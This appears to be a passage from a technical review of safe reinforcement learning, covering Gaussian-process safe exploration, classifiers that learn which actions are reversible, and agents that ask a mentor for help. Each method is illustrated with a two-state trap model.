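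Information can also come from nearby states. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) simulates a rover on Martian terrain and estimates which moves are safe with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts values at unvisited places from measurements nearby. The rover explored more than 80% of the area it could safely reach and stayed out of a crater. Without the requirement that it be able to return, it soon got stuck with no safe way to its next target. This approach works only if dangerous ground resembles its surroundings, and in the two-state model nothing in g resembles b.

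### Learning reversibility from experience

In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021) have the agent learn from its own experience which moves it can undo. According to *When to Ask for Help* (2022), the method trains a classifier on pairs of states that occur close together in the agent's data to predict whether a move from one state to the other is more likely than the reverse. If the agent often sees an intact vase before a broken one and never the other way round, the classifier learns that breaking the vase is irreversible.

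The result depends on how the agent collects its data. In one long run of the two-state model, every fall except perhaps the last has a matching return, so falls and returns are equally common whether a return takes ten steps or a million. The classifier therefore can't detect a near-trap. But if someone puts the agent back in g every 100 steps, then with the risky policy and q = 0.001, falls outnumber returns by about twelve to one, and the classifier would flag the fall. The information about the trap comes from earlier falls, most of which someone had to undo.

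*Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises using a fixed time window, which can miss a long route back, and a single threshold for blocking actions everywhere. It instead keeps a running estimate of how often the agent gets back within K steps. In the two-state model with K = 10, this estimate is 65% at q = 0.1 and 1% at q = 0.001. Unlike the order of the states, it measures how slow the exit is, up to the K-step limit. The agent still has to fall to produce this estimate, and the method also needs a way to roll the agent back.

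### Asking for help

The information can also come from another person. *When to Ask for Help* presents an agent that uses a reversibility classifier to check whether its current state is irreversible, and requests an intervention if so. This limits the time the agent wastes in b, but the agent asks only after it has entered b, so the request helps only if someone can move it out.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, let the agent ask a mentor before it acts and apply the answer to similar states. They prove that in processes with irreversible moves and infinitely many states, the average regret per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks can both shrink towards zero.

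In the two copies of the two-state model with swapped action labels, the agent can remove the risk of an early fall by asking once in g which action is safe, whatever the value of q. With many different states, asking in every one would take too many questions, so the agent needs to know when an earlier answer still applies.

An earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), stresses that an agent allowed to ask for help also needs a rule for when to ask. According to the paper, some earlier methods without outside help instead assume that the agent knows a safe policy from the start, that someone resets the agent periodically, and that it can observe the safety costs. In the two-state model, an agent that knows a safe policy already knows that it should stay. An agent with a mentor can learn this later, but the mentor must know it.
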